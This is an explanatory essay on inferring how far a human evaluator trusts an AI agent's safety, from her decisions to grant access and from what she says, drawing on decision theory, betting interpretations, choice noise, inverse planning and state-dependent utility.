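# Inferring what a human evaluator believes about an AI agent, from decisions and from self-report

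## What does it mean to read a belief off a decision?

When a person decides whether to let an AI agent enter a building, use a computer or reach the internet, the decision depends partly on how likely they think the agent is to misuse the access. An observer who knows what the person stands to gain and lose can therefore infer the belief from the decision. Economists and statisticians have used bets in this way for about a century. The other way to learn what someone believes is to ask them, and the two methods sometimes give different answers.

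Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, requests full access to a company's computer system. A safe agent will do its work and leave everything else alone, while an unsafe one will misuse the access. The evaluator, the person who judges the agent and decides what it may do, cannot tell which kind it is. She values the possible outcomes as follows.

| | Agent is safe | Agent is unsafe |
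|---|---|---|
| Grant full access | +10 | −90 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are utilities. They measure how much the evaluator values each outcome, which may differ from its price in money. The rule that assigns a utility to each outcome is her utility function. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so doubling every number in the table and adding 5 would not change her decisions.

Her credence is her degree of belief that the agent is safe, a probability from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. At a credence of 0.95, granting access has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5, which is more than the 0 she gets by refusing. At a credence of 0.8, it is 8 − 18 = −10, so refusing is better. The two options are equally good at 0.9, the threshold credence for this decision.

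According to the standard model of rational choice in the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, an action is rational if no available alternative has a higher expected utility, given the person's beliefs and desires. An observer who knows the person's desires can use the same model to infer her beliefs from her actions. If the evaluator grants access, and the table is right about what she values, her credence is at least 0.9. That range is her revealed belief. Her stated belief is the figure she gives when asked. If she says "about 80 per cent" and grants access anyway, the observer has to explain why the two don't match. Baccelli (2015) notes in *Do bets reveal beliefs* that economists favour inferring beliefs from decisions partly because this method is meant to find the beliefs on which a person is ready to act.

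### From bets to credences

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out how to measure beliefs from decisions in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. People had long measured belief by proposing a bet and finding the lowest odds the other person would take. Ramsey thought this method was sound in principle but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, people differ in how much they like gambling, and offering a bet may change the person's opinion.

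So he looked for the same structure in ordinary action. A traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is probably right, then sees someone across the fields who could tell him for certain. We can infer his confidence from how far he will walk to ask. Suppose the right road is better for him than the wrong one by 100 units, and the longest detour he will make is worse for him than no detour by 20 units. At that distance asking and not asking are equally good, so his probability of being wrong, times 100, must equal 20. His probability of being wrong is therefore 0.2, and his credence that he is on the right road is 0.8.

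This calculation assumes the utilities are known, but Ramsey wanted to measure those too. He began with a proposition whose truth does not matter to the person in itself, such as that a coin lands heads. If she prefers one prize to another, but does not mind which of them goes with heads and which with tails, her credence in heads is one half. An observer can then use the coin to compare differences in value. Suppose she is indifferent between a gamble that gives A on heads and D on tails and a gamble that gives B on heads and C on tails. Then A exceeds B by exactly as much as C exceeds D. Enough of these comparisons yield a utility scale, which the observer can use to measure her credence in anything else. For instance, an evaluator who finds granting access exactly as good as a sure outcome worth 5 has a credence of (5 + 90) / (10 + 90) = 0.95 that the agent is safe.

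Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, went further in 1937 and defined a person's probability by the rate at which she would bet. In the usual form of the definition, which Rabinowicz and Eriksson give in *Betting interpretation and the problem of interference*, a bet is fair for someone who is willing either to buy or to sell it. Her betting rate is the price divided by the stake, provided that this ratio stays the same from one fair bet to another. If a ticket pays a dollar when the agent is safe, an evaluator who would either buy or sell it for 95 cents has a betting rate of 0.95.

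De Finetti showed that a bettor can avoid a certain loss only if her betting rates obey the laws of probability. Suppose the evaluator's rate is 0.7 for "safe" and 0.4 for "unsafe". She will pay $1.10 for two $1 tickets, one on each outcome, and exactly one will pay out, so she loses ten cents whether or not the agent is safe. Baccelli observes that the method recovers beliefs only from people who are neutral towards risk, a weakness Ramsey had already seen. Someone who hates to lose might pay no more than $80,000 for a $100,000 ticket on an event she thinks is 95 per cent likely, so her betting rate would understate her credence.

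Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954), removed the need for risk neutrality by deriving probability and utility together. He starts from a person's preferences among acts, where an act is a list of what would happen in each possible state of the world. For example, the act "grant full access" yields +10 in the safe state and −90 in the unsafe one. Savage proved that if the preferences satisfy certain conditions, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function fixed apart from its zero and unit, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

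One way to measure an evaluator's credence that an agent is safe is to offer her a choice between a prize if the agent is safe and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. Suppose she bets on the agent when 80 balls are red and on the urn when 98 are. If she switches at 95, her credence is about 0.95. How much she values the prize doesn't affect the result, because both bets offer the same one. Savage built the comparison from preferences alone, without assuming known chances, but he also needed the prize's value not to affect the result, so one of his postulates requires that bets indicate the same beliefs whatever the stakes. Baccelli points out that this is a condition on the measuring technique, not a requirement of rationality, because a person's utility may depend on which state is true. For example, an election expert might dread one candidate so much that no winnings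 would matter to her if he won.

### A disposition to act, or a state behind the action

Suppose the evaluator refuses access but sincerely says she is 97 per cent sure the agent is safe. Whether she can be right about her own confidence depends partly on what a credence is.

On one view, a belief is a disposition to act. Being 97 per cent sure that the agent is safe means being ready to accept certain bets on its safety, to grant it access when the stakes are low enough, and to act accordingly in every other choice that depends on its safety. A single refusal could be a slip, but someone who would act in every case like a person with a credence of 0.6 has a credence of 0.6, whatever she says. Ramsey leaned towards this view. He argued that the strength of a belief could not be the strength of a feeling, because people have hardly any feeling about the things they take most for granted. Richard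 Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reads him as allowing that people may be able to introspect whether they believe something, but not reliably how strongly. Ramsey thought that someone judging the strength of her own belief is really judging how she would act in hypothetical circumstances. If so, "97 per cent" is a forecast of her own choices, and her refusal is evidence against it.

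Bradley also points out that the judgement about how one would act is presumably itself introspective, so Ramsey still relies on introspection. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced the psychological reading of his theory with one in which the laws of probability are a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

The rival view is that a credence is a state of mind that combines with desires to help cause action, and that can be present when no action follows. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek defended a view of this kind in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagined a Zen monk who has opinions about which mountain he is seeing but is so calm that he is indifferent among all outcomes. He has no preferences, among bets or anything else, from which anyone could derive a probability, yet he seems to believe some things more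 firmly than others. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that philosophers should take degree of belief as a basic concept and stop trying to define it by betting or preference.

The probabilities in Savage's theorem are unique only on the assumption that the person combines belief and value by taking expectations, so the theorem does not settle the matter. In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed how to drop that assumption. He replaced each probability p with a "belief score" of 9p + 1, so that scores run from 1 to 10, and changed the rule of choice to match. Under the new rule, the person multiplies each utility by its score, adds the results, and subtracts the plain sum of the utilities. An evaluator whose probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 has scores of 9.55 and 1.45. For granting access, the weighted sum is 9.55 × 10 − 1.45 × 90 = −35, and subtracting the plain sum, −80, gives 45, which is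 nine times the expected utility of 5. Refusing still gets 0. Both rules always produce the same choices, so no choice could show which of the two descriptions is true of her mind.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) conclude that theorems of this type cannot characterise degrees of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the derived functions need not match a person's actual beliefs and desires, but inference to the best explanation seems to favour the expected-utility reading. This second view is more useful here. An observer can translate Zynda's scores back into probabilities, and the scores give no reason to think that the evaluator is more or less confident than her choices suggest. The monk is a better objection because his case separates belief from choice completely, but few people who control access to computer systems are indifferent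 to what happens to those systems.

How much the dispute matters depends on why the observer wants to know what the evaluator believes. If he wants to predict her next decision, her dispositions are enough. But she may know a lot about the agent, and he may want to use her judgement to decide whether to trust it himself. Baccelli considers this use when he imagines consulting an expert to help with one's own decision. The observer then wants to learn about whatever in her mind responds to the evidence about the agent. Her choices and her statements are both signs of it, and neither has authority over the other by definition.

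### Acting as if

A guard at a laboratory gate treats every visitor as hostile, searching each bag and letting nobody walk in alone. If a colleague asked whether she thought a courier was an attacker, she would say of course not.

Expected utility alone can explain some of a guard's conduct. If missing an attacker is 100,000 times as bad as carrying out a search, she should search anyone whose probability of being hostile is above 1 in 100,000. A guard who searches a courier because she thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he is hostile is acting on her belief and on the stakes. But suppose she would search her own brother just as thoroughly, though she is as certain that he is harmless as she is of anything. Her conduct then no longer varies with her credence, because she has adopted "this visitor is hostile" as a premise for the job.

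Philosophers use the term "acceptance" for treating a claim as true for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished it from belief in "Belief and Acceptance" (1989). He described belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true, which people don't choose, and acceptance as a policy of using the claim as a premise, which they can choose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and reason from that premise throughout a trial while privately thinking him guilty.

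Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), added that acceptance depends on context. Someone planning building work on a tight budget may take it for granted that every item will cost the top of the builder's estimate. But if he is offered a side bet on the final bill, he will reason from what he actually expects. A person can have practical reasons to accept something in one context and not in another, but belief doesn't change between contexts in this way because it depends on evidence. One such practical reason is caution, and another is loyalty to a friend, which can push towards trust.

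Acceptance can therefore make a revealed belief lower or higher than the evaluator's actual credence. If a company tells its evaluators to treat every new agent as unsafe for the first month, one of them may refuse access with a credence of 0.99, and an observer who ignores the rule will infer that her credence is below 0.9. Another evaluator may grant access because a colleague built the agent and checking up on it would seem insulting. An observer can look for acceptance by asking what would have changed the decision. If strong new evidence about the agent would not have changed it, the decision is weak evidence of the evaluator's credence. A strict dispositionalist might correctly reply that her other dispositions, such as her readiness to take a side bet, still fix what she believes, but the observer usually sees only the access decision.

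### What the inference needs

An observer needs to know the evaluator's utility function to infer her credence from a grant or a refusal. With the payoffs in the table, an evaluator with a credence of 0.95 grants access. If she privately assigns −990 to misuse of the system, granting has an expected utility of 9.5 − 49.5 = −40, so she refuses even though her credence is still 0.95. An observer who assumed the table's −90 would wrongly infer that she had less confidence in the agent.

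The choice must also follow from her belief and her utilities. A rule, a habit or a careless click can produce the same grant or refusal as a considered judgement. The more likely such a cause is, the less we can infer about her belief from the decision.

The observer must also know what options the evaluator saw. Steele and Stefánsson (2015), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, remark that a person and an outside observer have different evidence about how that person perceives a decision problem, because only the person can introspect. Suppose the evaluator knows of a third option, limited access, worth 6 with a safe agent and −10 with an unsafe one. At a credence of 0.95 that the agent is safe, limited access has an expected utility of 5.7 − 0.5 = 5.2, compared with 5 for full access, so she refuses the request for full access and offers limited access instead. If the log records only the refusal,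 an observer who thinks she had two options will conclude that her credence was at most 0.9.

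## How much does one decision to grant access reveal?

An observer who knows the evaluator's utilities and options can work out which credences would have led her to grant access. Let G be the gain from admitting a safe agent, L the loss from admitting an unsafe one, and p her credence that the agent is safe. If refusing is worth 0, granting is at least as good when pG − (1 − p)L is 0 or more, which happens when

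p ≥ L / (G + L).

In the running example, G is 10 and L is 90, so the threshold is 0.9. A single decision therefore gives only a bound on her credence. After a refusal, for instance, the observer cannot tell whether she thinks the agent is almost certainly malicious or is 89 per cent sure that it is safe.

Whether he learns more from a grant or a refusal depends on the stakes. With a loss of 990 instead of 90, the threshold is 0.99, so a grant shows that she is nearly certain, while a refusal rules out almost nothing. With a loss of 1, the threshold is about 0.09, and a refusal narrows her credence to a small range.

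Refusing a safe agent can also do harm. If it means missing a deadline, worth −5, then admitting the agent is better than refusing it by 15, and the threshold falls to 90/105, or about 0.86. The threshold depends only on such differences between admitting and refusing. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that the four values in a table of this kind reduce to a single number, the threshold. The observer still has to get the differences right. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) describes a wife whose choice of insurance reveals how likely she thinks her sick husband is to recover only if we know how much money is worth to her if he recovers and if he doesn't.

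Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the threshold in 1975. If treating a sick patient brings a net benefit B and treating a healthy one a net harm H, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is at least 1/(1 + B/H). This equals H/(B + H), so the formula is the same.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) reports that doctors have made little use of the threshold model because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones they act on. The gap may arise because people often don't maximise expected utility, or because analysts sometimes count the same outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the utilities.

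An observer of access decisions can make the second mistake too. Suppose an unsafe agent misuses its access one time in three. Misuse has a utility of −290, and otherwise the agent does work with a utility of 10. The expected utility of admitting an unsafe agent is then (2/3) × 10 − (1/3) × 290 = −90, so the −90 in the table already includes the chance that the agent doesn't misuse its access. An evaluator at the threshold has a credence of 0.9 that the agent is safe, but her credence that it won't misuse its access is 0.9 + 0.1 × (2/3), or about 0.967. An observer who treats −90 as the utility of misuse itself would wrongly infer that the second credence is 0.9.

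### Bounds from several decisions

Suppose the agent also asks for read-only access to a separate set of files. Granting it is worth 5 if the agent is safe and −5 if it is unsafe, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5. An evaluator who grants read-only access and refuses full access has a credence between 0.5 and 0.9 that the agent is safe.

Each further request narrows the remaining range if its threshold falls inside that range. An observer who can set the stakes can halve the range each time, so seven requests reduce the full range of 0 to 1 to a width of less than 0.01. Usually, though, he can't choose the requests. Laidlaw and Russell study the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the probabilities and wants to find the threshold. They show that the number of decisions he needs is inversely proportional to the margin of error he will accept, and that it grows when few cases fall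 near the threshold. The same reasoning applies when the thresholds are known and the credence is not. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, locating a credence to within about 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions.

Laidlaw and Russell also show that easy cases are useless for this purpose. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whom a perfect test has cleared, so that decision doesn't show how someone weighs freedom against public health. Similarly, if everyone would grant a request whatever they thought of the agent, granting it doesn't show what the evaluator thinks of the agent.

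A third option changes the range, as limited access did in the earlier example. If she must choose between full access, read-only access and nothing, full access has to beat both alternatives. The expected utility of full access is 100p − 90 and that of read-only access is 10p − 5, so the two are equal at a credence of about 0.944. Choosing read-only access therefore puts her credence between 0.5 and 0.944.

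### When she learns something between decisions

Combining the bounds also assumes that her credence was the same each time. Suppose she allows read-only access on Monday with a credence of 0.6, watches the agent work all week, and grants full access on Friday with a credence of 0.95. An observer who treats both decisions as evidence of one credence will conclude that it was at least 0.9, which is true for Friday but not for Monday. If she had granted full access on Monday and refused read-only access on Friday, no single credence would explain both decisions. The observer might then think she was irrational, when in fact she had lowered her credence after reading an incident report on Wednesday.

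In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) consider an observer who knows a person's utilities but not what information she received. In one example, a chief executive can pay 1 to start a project and another 1 to continue it. If she does both, the project returns 4 under good conditions and nothing under bad ones. Starting and then stopping loses 1 under any conditions, which leaves her worse off than never starting, but it makes sense if she had good news before the first payment and bad news before the second.

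There is a limit to how often this can happen. An executive who stops loses 1, and one who continues gains at most 2. If a fraction f of the executives who face this choice start and then stop, the average payoff is at most 2(1 − f) − f = 2 − 3f, which is negative when f is more than two-thirds. No pattern of news could then make all their choices rational. An observer with records of many evaluators can use this kind of argument without knowing what each of them knew.

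It also works for one evaluator who judges many agents. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024), in *Revealed Information*, derive the conditions under which how often someone makes each choice is consistent with her utilities, her prior beliefs and some source of information. For example, suppose the evaluator thinks, before looking at any agents, that 70 per cent of those sent to her are safe. After she looks, her credences that each agent is safe must still average 0.7. If she needs a credence of at least 0.9 to grant full access, she can grant it to at most 0.7/0.9, or 78 per cent, of the agents. If she grants it to 90 per cent, either she is not choosing rationally or the observer is wrong about her utilities or her prior.

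De Oliveira and Lamba assume that what a person learns does not depend on what she does. This is often false for access decisions, because granting an agent access is a good way to learn about it. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, extend the result to such cases. When a grant will teach the evaluator something, it is worth more to her, so its threshold is lower. Suppose a week of read-only access would show her for certain whether the agent is safe, and she could then give a safe one full access. Read-only access now leads to 5 + 10 = 15 if the agent is safe and −5 if it is not. If she would otherwise refuse the agent any access, her threshold is 5/20 = 0.25. An observer who still used 0.5 would overestimate her confidence that the agent is safe.

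The simplest remedy is to combine only the decisions she made before learning anything new. Otherwise the observer has to model what she learned. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models a person who updates her beliefs after each observation and bases each action on her latest beliefs. The observer infers her beliefs at each step from her actions, so he needs to know or guess what she could see at each step.

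### More than two kinds of agent

Real agents may be careless without being malicious. Suppose that admitting an agent is worth +10 if it is safe, −20 if it is careless and −90 if it is malicious. If the evaluator's credences in these are s, c and m, which add up to 1, she grants access when

10s − 20c − 90m ≥ 0.

This is one linear constraint on the probabilities. If she is sure the agent is not careless, she grants access only if s, her credence in "safe", is at least 0.9. If she is sure it is not malicious, two-thirds is enough. After a grant, an observer can infer only that s is at least two-thirds, and he doesn't know how she divides the rest between "careless" and "malicious".

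Her possible credences form a triangle, with certainty about one of the agent's possible natures at each corner. Each request divides the triangle along a straight line, and her decision shows the observer which side her credences are on. To find the exact point, he needs two different requests about which she is indifferent. Suppose she is indifferent about the first request and also about a second, worth 10 if the agent is safe and −40 otherwise. Her indifference about the second request implies that s = 0.8, and substituting this into the equation for the first gives c ≈ 0.14 and m ≈ 0.06. Each additional nature the agent might have requires another such request.

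### The option to test

So far the evaluator has had to decide based on what she already believed. Now suppose she can run a test that reduces her utility by 1 and always shows whether the agent is safe. If it is, she grants access and her utility is 10 − 1 = 9. If it isn't, she refuses and her utility is −1. Testing therefore has an expected utility of 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1.

Granting access without a test has an expected utility of 100p − 90. This is at least as good as testing when 90p ≥ 89, so her credence p must be at least 0.989. Refusing without a test is at least as good as testing only when 10p − 1 ≤ 0, so p must be 0.10 or lower. If p is between these two values, she should test.

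| Her decision | Credence if there is no test | Credence if she can test for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant without testing | 0.9 to 1 | 0.989 to 1 |
| Test first | – | 0.10 to 0.989 |
| Refuse outright | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.10 |

An observer who doesn't know about the test will misread both a grant and a refusal. He will take a grant to mean that the evaluator's credence that the agent is safe is at least 0.9, when it is at least 0.989. His error about a refusal is much larger, because he allows for a credence as high as 0.9 when she must think the agent is probably unsafe. If the log shows "not granted" while the test is still running, he may also count her as having refused, although she might be 98 per cent sure that the agent is safe.

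If the test costs t, the two thresholds are t/G and 1 − t/L. As t rises, they move closer together, and they meet at 0.9 when t is 9. Above that cost she has no reason to test, so her decision again shows only whether her probability is above or below 0.9.

Most tests make mistakes, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) takes this into account. It gives formulas for a "testing" threshold, below which a doctor should withhold treatment, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which she should treat without testing. Both depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks. In the access decision, suppose the test passes every safe agent but also passes one unsafe agent in ten. Testing, and then admitting any agent that passes, now has an expected utility of 10p − 0.1 × 90 × (1 − p) − 1 = 19p − 10. The upper threshold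 hardly changes, at 0.988, but the lower one rises from 0.10 to 10/19, or about 0.53. So to interpret a refusal, an observer needs to know how accurate the evaluator thought the test was.

### Choice noise

An evaluator may also choose the worse option some of the time, a tendency known as choice noise. The most common way to model it is the logit rule, under which the chance that she grants access is

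1 / (1 + exp(−b(100p − 90))).

The expected utility of granting is 100p − 90, compared with 0 for refusing, and b measures how closely she follows that difference. When b is 0, she grants half the time, whatever p is. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey such models in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that as the noise shrinks to zero, the person always takes the best option, which brings back the sharp threshold.

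| Credence that the agent is safe | Chance of a grant, b = 0.1 | Chance of a grant, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 27% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 62% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 73% | more than 99.9% |

A grant no longer proves that her credence is at least 0.9, but the observer can still use Bayes' rule to work out how probable that is. He multiplies his prior probability for each credence by the chance that she would grant access at that credence, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

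Suppose he starts with a uniform prior, considering every credence from 0 to 1 equally likely. Of 10,000 evaluators whose credences are spread evenly over that range, 1,000 have a credence of at least 0.9. When b is 0.1, about 620 of those 1,000 grant access. So do about 693 of the other 9,000, a small share of a much larger group. Of the 1,313 who grant access, then, 47 per cent have a credence of at least 0.9.

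When b is 1, about 931 of the 1,000 confident evaluators grant access and only 69 of the others do. The proportion is then 93 per cent. Integrating the logit rule gives the result for any b:

Probability that p ≥ 0.9 after a grant = [ln(1 + exp(10b)) − ln 2] / [ln(1 + exp(10b)) − ln(1 + exp(−90b))].

This is 0.620/1.313 for b = 0.1 and 9.307/10.000 for b = 1.

The noisy grant is still good evidence that her credence is at or above the threshold, raising the probability from 10 per cent to 47 per cent. But it no longer supports a tight bound. When b is 0.1, an observer can be 95 per cent sure only that her credence is above 0.63, compared with 0.896 when b is 1. A refusal is less informative. When b is 0.1, it raises the probability that her credence is below 0.9 from 90 per cent to 96 per cent.

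His prior matters more when the noise is greater. If he already knew that her credence was between 0.8 and 1, the 47 per cent would rise to 62, while the 93 per cent would hardly change. Further grants also raise the probability. With b at 0.1 and the original prior, a second grant on the same terms raises it from 47 per cent to 67, and a third to 78.

Those last two figures assume that the noise is independent from one decision to the next. Rawat and Rust describe this as a restrictive assumption, which researchers make largely to keep computation manageable. It fails badly for an evaluator who approves every request without reading it, because her later grants add no information beyond what her first one gave.

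The logit rule doesn't specify where the noise comes from. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, the person always makes the best choice, but she has reasons that the observer cannot see. Much of the machine-learning work derives the formula by adding a reward for randomness to the person's goals. On the economic reading, someone observing access decisions can safely treat some hidden reasons as noise, such as the evaluator having had a tiring day. But if the hidden reason was a phone call from someone who had tested the agent, the call changed her credence, and treating it as noise would lead the observer to discount a change in the belief he wants to measure.

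If he sees many decisions by the same evaluator and knows b, he can use the noise in her decisions to calculate her exact credence, p. The logarithm of her odds of granting a request equals b(100p − 90). If she grants 62 per cent of identical requests and b is 0.1, then 100p − 90 is about 5 and her credence is 0.95. But if b is 1, the same 62 per cent means a credence of about 0.905. He therefore can't use the frequency alone to separate how sure she is from how carefully she chooses. In principle, he can separate them by comparing requests with different stakes, because the stakes change the expected utilities while b stays the same.

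Economists have used the same logic on real decisions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about how serve direction affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could do this because it was reasonable to assume that a player values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0, and because they restricted the form the beliefs could take. Without such assumptions, different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same behaviour equally well.

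### How people read beliefs from actions

People make inferences like these all the time without doing any calculations. A standard account in cognitive science, called "inverse planning", is that an observer assumes others act more or less rationally and works back from their actions to their states of mind.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested a model of this kind with short animations in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). In one, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck parked nearby. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, though no such truck appeared.

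The model infers this using Bayes' rule. It calculates how likely the student's path would be under each of many combinations of beliefs and desires, and weights the combinations accordingly. To allow for imperfect choices, it uses the softmax rule, which becomes the logit rule when there are only two options. The main difference from the access example is that the model infers the student's desires together with his beliefs, whereas the observer there already knows the evaluator's utilities.

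In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's beliefs and desires in 73 scenes. For beliefs, the correlation between the model and the average rating was 0.91 across seven types of scene and 0.78 across individual scenes. A version in which the student always knew where the trucks were could not predict the belief ratings. A formula based only on how the student moved did almost as well as the full model on beliefs, with a correlation of 0.77, but much worse on desires, where its correlation was 0.62 and the full model's was 0.91. The second experiment gives better evidence that people reason about minds. In it, 176 people had to work out where three hidden food carts stood from a character's route alone. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, and the movement formula's was 0.61.

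Both the model and the viewers drew weaker conclusions when the student went straight to the nearby truck. He might have preferred that truck to anything behind the building, in which case his beliefs about the other parking space would not have affected his choice. Similarly, if an evaluator would have granted access whatever she believed, we can't infer her beliefs from the grant.

A decision can also reflect social ties, which *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds to the model because they affect the downsides of an action. When two friends share several dishes, a standard model attributes this to their wanting to taste every dish and leaves out their friendship. Similarly, an evaluator may grant access because a colleague built the agent.

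The correlations in these experiments show that people's inferences resemble the model's, not that the inferences are correct. The student was a triangle on a screen, so there were no real beliefs to check the inferences against. The researchers also left out five scenes in which the student's path didn't fit the assumption that he was acting rationally. Baker and colleagues suggest that people plan well when they walk towards food, and that observers may wrongly expect equally good planning in situations where people choose badly. An observer who makes this mistake about access decisions sets b too high. If the evaluator's true b is 0.1 and the observer assumes it is 1, then after one grant he will be 93 per cent sure that her credence is at least 0.9, when he should be 47 per cent sure.

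## What if the evaluator's utility function is not fully known?

An unsafe agent may do more harm to a company than to the person who let it in. Suppose misuse has a utility of −90 for the company, but head office would pay for most of the repairs, so admitting an unsafe agent is worth only −40 to the evaluator. Her threshold is 40/(10 + 40) = 0.80, so she grants access with a credence of 0.83. An observer who uses the company's figure will wrongly conclude that her credence is at least 0.9.

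He can allow for this if he knows roughly what she has at stake. If her loss is between 40 and 90, a grant shows that her credence is at least 0.8, and a refusal shows that it is at most 0.9. If her gain could also be anything from 5 to 20, her threshold could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.95, and a grant shows only that her credence is at least 0.67.

Even a complete record of everything the evaluator would ever choose could fail to determine her credence, so inferring the missing utilities from her other decisions may not be enough.

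### Two evaluators who always choose alike

Anna is 92 per cent sure that an agent is safe, and she has the utilities of the running example. Ruth gives it only a 50 per cent chance of being safe, but she gains more than Anna from a safe agent and loses much less from an unsafe one.

| | Anna | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the agent is safe | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Full access, if safe / if unsafe | +10 / −90 | +18.4 / −14.4 |
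| Read-only access, if safe / if unsafe | +5 / −5 | +9.2 / −0.8 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of full access | 2 | 2 |
| Expected utility of read-only access | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Anna and Ruth both grant full access if they can only grant or refuse it, and both prefer read-only access when they can offer it. They will also agree about every other request if Ruth's utilities are always 1.84 times Anna's when the agent is safe and 0.16 times Anna's when it is unsafe.

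There is a Ruth for every credence strictly between 0 and 1. Let p be a person's credence that the agent is safe, and let u(safe) and u(unsafe) be her utilities for some option. For any other credence q, multiply her utilities in the safe state by p/q and those in the unsafe state by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The expected utility of the option is then

q × (p/q) × u(safe) + (1 − q) × ((1 − p)/(1 − q)) × u(unsafe) = p × u(safe) + (1 − p) × u(unsafe).

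The q's cancel, so each option keeps its expected utility and the person makes the same choices. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives this proof for any finite number of states.

Offering different stakes doesn't help tell Anna and Ruth apart, because the same two multipliers apply to every option. Choice noise doesn't help either if it follows the logit rule, which depends only on expected utilities. New evidence also doesn't help if both women update by Bayes' rule and agree on how strong the evidence is. Anna and Ruth will both stop granting full access once they see evidence more than 1.28 times as likely to come from an unsafe agent as from a safe one.

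An observer can still infer the product of credence and utility in each state from their choices. For full access, the products are 9.2 and −7.2 for both women. The observer can also infer that neither woman is certain which state is true, since she would ignore outcomes in any state to which she gave zero probability.

### When a dollar is worth more in one state

Savage's theorem does not rule this out, because the probability function it yields is unique only on the assumption that a prize is worth the same to the person whichever state is true. Suppose a $1,000 bonus is worth 1 to Anna whether or not the agent is safe. For Ruth to make the same choices as Anna, the bonus must be worth 1.84 to her if the agent is safe and 0.16 if it is not. An observer who assumes that money has the same value in both states will therefore attribute Anna's beliefs to Ruth.

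Ruth's utility for money depends on whether the agent is safe, which economists call state-dependent utility. For example, an evaluator who expects to lose her job if the agent is unsafe may need money more in that case. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that the agent is safe, but a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if it were not. An observer offers her the earlier choice between betting on the agent and betting on the urn. The urn bet can pay out even if the agent is unsafe, so she switches to it when the proportion of red balls passes 0.95/(0.95 + 2 × 0.05), or about 0.905. The observer will conclude that her credence is 0.905 when it is actually 0.95.

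Baccelli discusses a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon, so his opinion of her chances is worth having, and a decision theorist tries to learn it by offering him bets. If she lives, x dollars have a utility of x for him. If she dies, the utility of money for him may change in several ways.

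| If she dies, he will | Utility of x dollars | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| become more cautious | √x | no consistent belief |
| give up worldly things | −x | her death is less likely than something impossible |
| care about nothing | constant | her death has a probability of 0 |
| enjoy money half as much | x/2 | her survival has a probability of 2/3 |

The cautious Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of living. When the prize is $100, he would rather bet on a one-in-ten event that can occur only if she lives than on her death, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. When the prize is $9, he would rather bet on her death. An observer could tell from this inconsistency, as from the ascetic's preference for less money, that something was wrong. In the last two rows he has the same belief about his wife's chances, but his bets satisfy all of Savage's conditions, so the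 observer gets a wrong answer and cannot tell from the bets that it is wrong.

Savage replied by describing the outcomes more fully, so that "$50 and she lives" and "$50 and she dies" count as different prizes. Baccelli objects that the theory then requires Mr Smith to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one that gives him "$50 and she lives" even if she dies. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious but, Tsakas reports, was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

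### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

Baccelli argues that the simplicity of Anna's description, which supposes that a dollar is always worth a dollar, is not a good reason to prefer it to Ruth's. Simplicity is a good reason to keep a convenient theory that is slightly wrong about behaviour, but these two descriptions agree about all behaviour, so neither approximates the other. Economists who study insurance also routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

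Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann reached a more general conclusion in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which specifies what someone wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and proved that some absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest possible one.

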